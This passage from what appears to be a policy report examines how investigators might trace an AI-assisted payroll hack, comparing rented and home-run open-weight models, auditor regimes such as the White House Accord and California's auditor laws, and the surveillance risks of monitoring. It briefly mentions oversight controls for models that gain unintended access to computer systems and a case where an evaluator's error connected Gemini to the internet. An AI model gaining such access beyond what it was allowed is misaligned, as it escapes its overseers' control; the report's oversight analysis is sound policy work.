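If the man runs an open-weight model at home, he avoids every company in the chain. A model with 30 billion parameters, each compressed to half a byte, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits in the memory of a single high-end gaming card. The table compares what investigators could still use if he rented a machine and if he owned one.

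| Signal | Rented machine | His own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for the chips | Provider's account and bill | Perhaps a shop's sales record |
| Download of the model | Hosting platform's records, if it keeps them | The same |
| Connections to the payroll server | Provider's network records | Internet provider's records, which a proxy can obscure |
| Power use | Provider's meters | Looks like a computer game |
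| Prompts and tool calls | On the rented disk, until he erases it | On his own disk, if the police seize it in time |
| Traces on the payroll server | Yes | Yes |

Most of these signals are weak individually. If a million people have downloaded the model, a download record proves almost nothing. But suppose an internet provider can narrow the source of the attack to 500 households that share a network address, and one household in 500 has downloaded the model. Download records would then point investigators to the man's household and about one innocent household. The records would miss his household if he had copied the model from a friend.

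A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing it, and keep the weights private if the tests find any. This works only before release, because nobody can recall copies from other people's computers. Even then, developers in other countries may publish a similar model. Some crimes have a later step that other companies can watch. For example, somebody who designs a dangerous virus with an open-weight model may still have to order DNA from a company that screens its orders. A computer break-in has no such step, so it matters more that the target defends itself, as the shipping firm could have done by replacing the leaked password.

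A ban on open-weight models would also remove their benefits. Hugging Face used one to analyse the attack on its own servers. People who distrust a company or a government can use them to ask questions without leaving a record with either.

### Four ways to check the owners

Governments can rely on companies' own reports, have independent experts check them, look at the records themselves, or build public computing capacity.

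| Arrangement | What outsiders can learn | Help in the payroll case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | What the company chooses or the law requires | Fast, if the company is willing | The company judges itself |
| Independent auditors | Whether controls and logs work | Indirect, through better detection next time | They depend on the company for access and often for pay |
| Embedded evaluators | How staff handle incidents day to day | Within hours, if they may see customer data | The same, and they may come to think like the staff |
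| Direct government access | Potentially everything | Within minutes, in theory | Surveillance and political abuse |
| Publicly owned capacity | What happens on public machines | None, unless the man uses them | Criminals can go elsewhere |

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach of California's SB 53 as "trust but verify". The law lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, and gives public bodies powers to check what the companies report. Singer and colleagues add that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI, without which these checks would achieve little.

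Their report also shows how small the pool of experts is. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. This isn't evidence of bias, but it will be hard to find auditors who know the subject and have no ties to the companies.

#### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of oversight:

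- internal controls that monitor models during training and use for risks such as hacking, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to computer systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's own board, which receives reports from the team and the auditor.

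At a meeting on 3 December, the companies and the White House set dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards and "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

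The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Crowell & Moring note that it says only that the steps might become law "over time". Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that the Accord establishes no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. A company can therefore choose its own auditor, agree on a narrow set of tests and have the results sent to its own directors.

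The agreement could still be useful because a named team and a board committee would make it harder for senior managers to claim afterwards that nobody had told them about a warning. But Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest compute providers, have not signed it, and neither have most deployers. The December milestones also emphasise models that enter systems unexpectedly, so they address control incidents more directly than criminal misuse.

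#### California's auditor rules

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) concerns the registration of auditors, and SB 813 creates a higher tier of "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in AI risks. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls that AI companies need to comply with state law, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains.

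Auditors may not take a job if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not assess their own earlier work. Someone who was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. A verification organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result.

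Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to speed up the work and asked experts to study whether verification organisations should have staff on site at the leading developers. The state must publish its criteria for these organisations by 1 May 2027. It must also open the auditor registry that year, but Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the date.

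The bigger concern is that companies choose their own auditors. Even if a company can't make payment depend on a favourable result, it can hire a different auditor the next year. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The governor's panel recommended making independent tests compulsory, licensing auditors, and considering whether state officials should assign them.

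An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, run by Esther Duflo and colleagues, offers good evidence that such changes can work. Some factories chose and paid their auditors as usual. Others were randomly assigned auditors, who got a fixed fee from a common fund and faced spot checks. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their emissions. The experiment changed several rules at once, so assignment alone may not explain the results. Pollution is also much easier to measure than a model's safety.

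Letting the state assign auditors has its own risk, because officials could send friendly auditors to companies they like and hostile ones to the rest. Choosing at random from a large enough pool of licensed auditors would reduce that risk. The auditors must also be competent. Irregular was independent of Google, but its own mistake connected Gemini to the internet.

Embedded evaluators need access as much as independence. In the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, nearly all the data came from a week that OpenAI had requested. To keep the company from deciding what they see, evaluators should be able to request any relevant record, speak to staff without a manager present and alert an authority without the company's approval.

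#### Government access and public computing

In June 2026, Trump ordered the creation of a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before release. Officials can learn from these examinations what a model can do, but not how customers later use it. To catch the man in the payroll case directly, officials would need access to live conversations, which is much more intrusive, and staff to handle the alarms.

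A public body avoids the dispute over access on machines it owns, because it is the compute provider. It can decide which records to keep and give independent researchers the chips they need to test models. California's panel proposes funding CalCompute, a planned public cloud, with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. During his campaign, Governor-elect Becerra supported funding CalCompute.

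The surcharge might not buy much computing time. If companies paid auditors $100 million a year and the state added 10%, it would raise $10 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 570 chips for a year, compared with the 10,000 in the start-up's training run. The surcharge would also make audits more expensive while they are still voluntary. CalCompute's main purpose is fair access to computing. It could support good auditors, but it can't monitor anything on private machines.

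### The danger of mass surveillance

Measures that help detect misuse also make it easier to monitor innocent people. Identity checks, for example, would link a user's verified name to whatever they have told a model about their health, sexuality or political views.

Until recently, a government that collected everyone's messages could not afford to have people read them all. AI removes much of the protection this gave people. For the developer that generates a trillion tokens a day, a small classifier with a billion parameters would need about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to process a day's output. At 40% utilisation, 58 of the chips in the earlier examples could do this in a day. Processing the prompts as well would take more chips, but still a tiny part of the developer's fleet.

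Governments have used private companies for large-scale surveillance before. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency was collecting foreigners' communications from companies including Google, Microsoft and Facebook. PRISM had a legal basis and court supervision, but it also collected messages from Americans in contact with the targets.

Officials can also extend a monitoring system beyond its original purpose. A classifier that flags questions about nerve agents can flag questions about an illegal protest if officials change its list of forbidden topics. In a country where criticising the president is a crime, a law against using AI to break the law covers using it to write a speech that criticises the president. Even if officials never abuse the system, people who fear abuse may stop asking a model about abortion, addiction or their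 employer's misconduct.

False alarms would make the harm worse. If a government scanned 5 million accounts and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it would have a list of 5,000 innocent people. A customer wrongly flagged by a developer can lose an account, but a government's mistake can lead to a police raid, a refused visa or a place on a watch list that the person never learns about.

Officials can also put pressure on the companies. The White House designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to The American Bazaar. California responded that it would assess any company with that label for itself and might continue to do business with it. The designation alone doesn't show a political motive, but a company that could lose federal contracts has a strong reason to agree when officials informally ask for a user's name or want a model to refuse certain questions. The government's ability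 to force a model off the market, as it did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, adds to that pressure.

The best protection is to collect less data. Compute providers can keep customer files and report only high-risk cases, as Egan and Heim propose. Zero data retention and confidential computing go further by keeping content out of reach, but investigators then lose evidence. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that required telecoms companies to keep records of everybody's calls and messages for at least six months, because it interfered too broadly with privacy. A law that made developers keep every prompt for a year could face a similar challenge.

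The law can require a judge's approval before officials see names or conversations in the data companies keep, and can prohibit officials from using the data to pursue anything except the crimes the law lists. The agency that supervises AI safety should not be able to pass conversations to the police or immigration officials without a new court order. In 2024 the US Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. But a company has to be willing to challenge officials in court, and one that wants government contracts may not be.

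Secrecy can make these safeguards useless, because people can't challenge a search they don't know about. Authorities should notify users once an investigation no longer requires secrecy, and an independent inspector should be able to examine a log of every official search. Companies and governments should also publish the number of accounts that officials asked about, the types of crime involved, and how many cases led to charges. If the number of accounts rose from 200 one year to 20,000 the next with no increase in charges, legislators could see, without learning anyone's name, that officials were asking about too many accounts.
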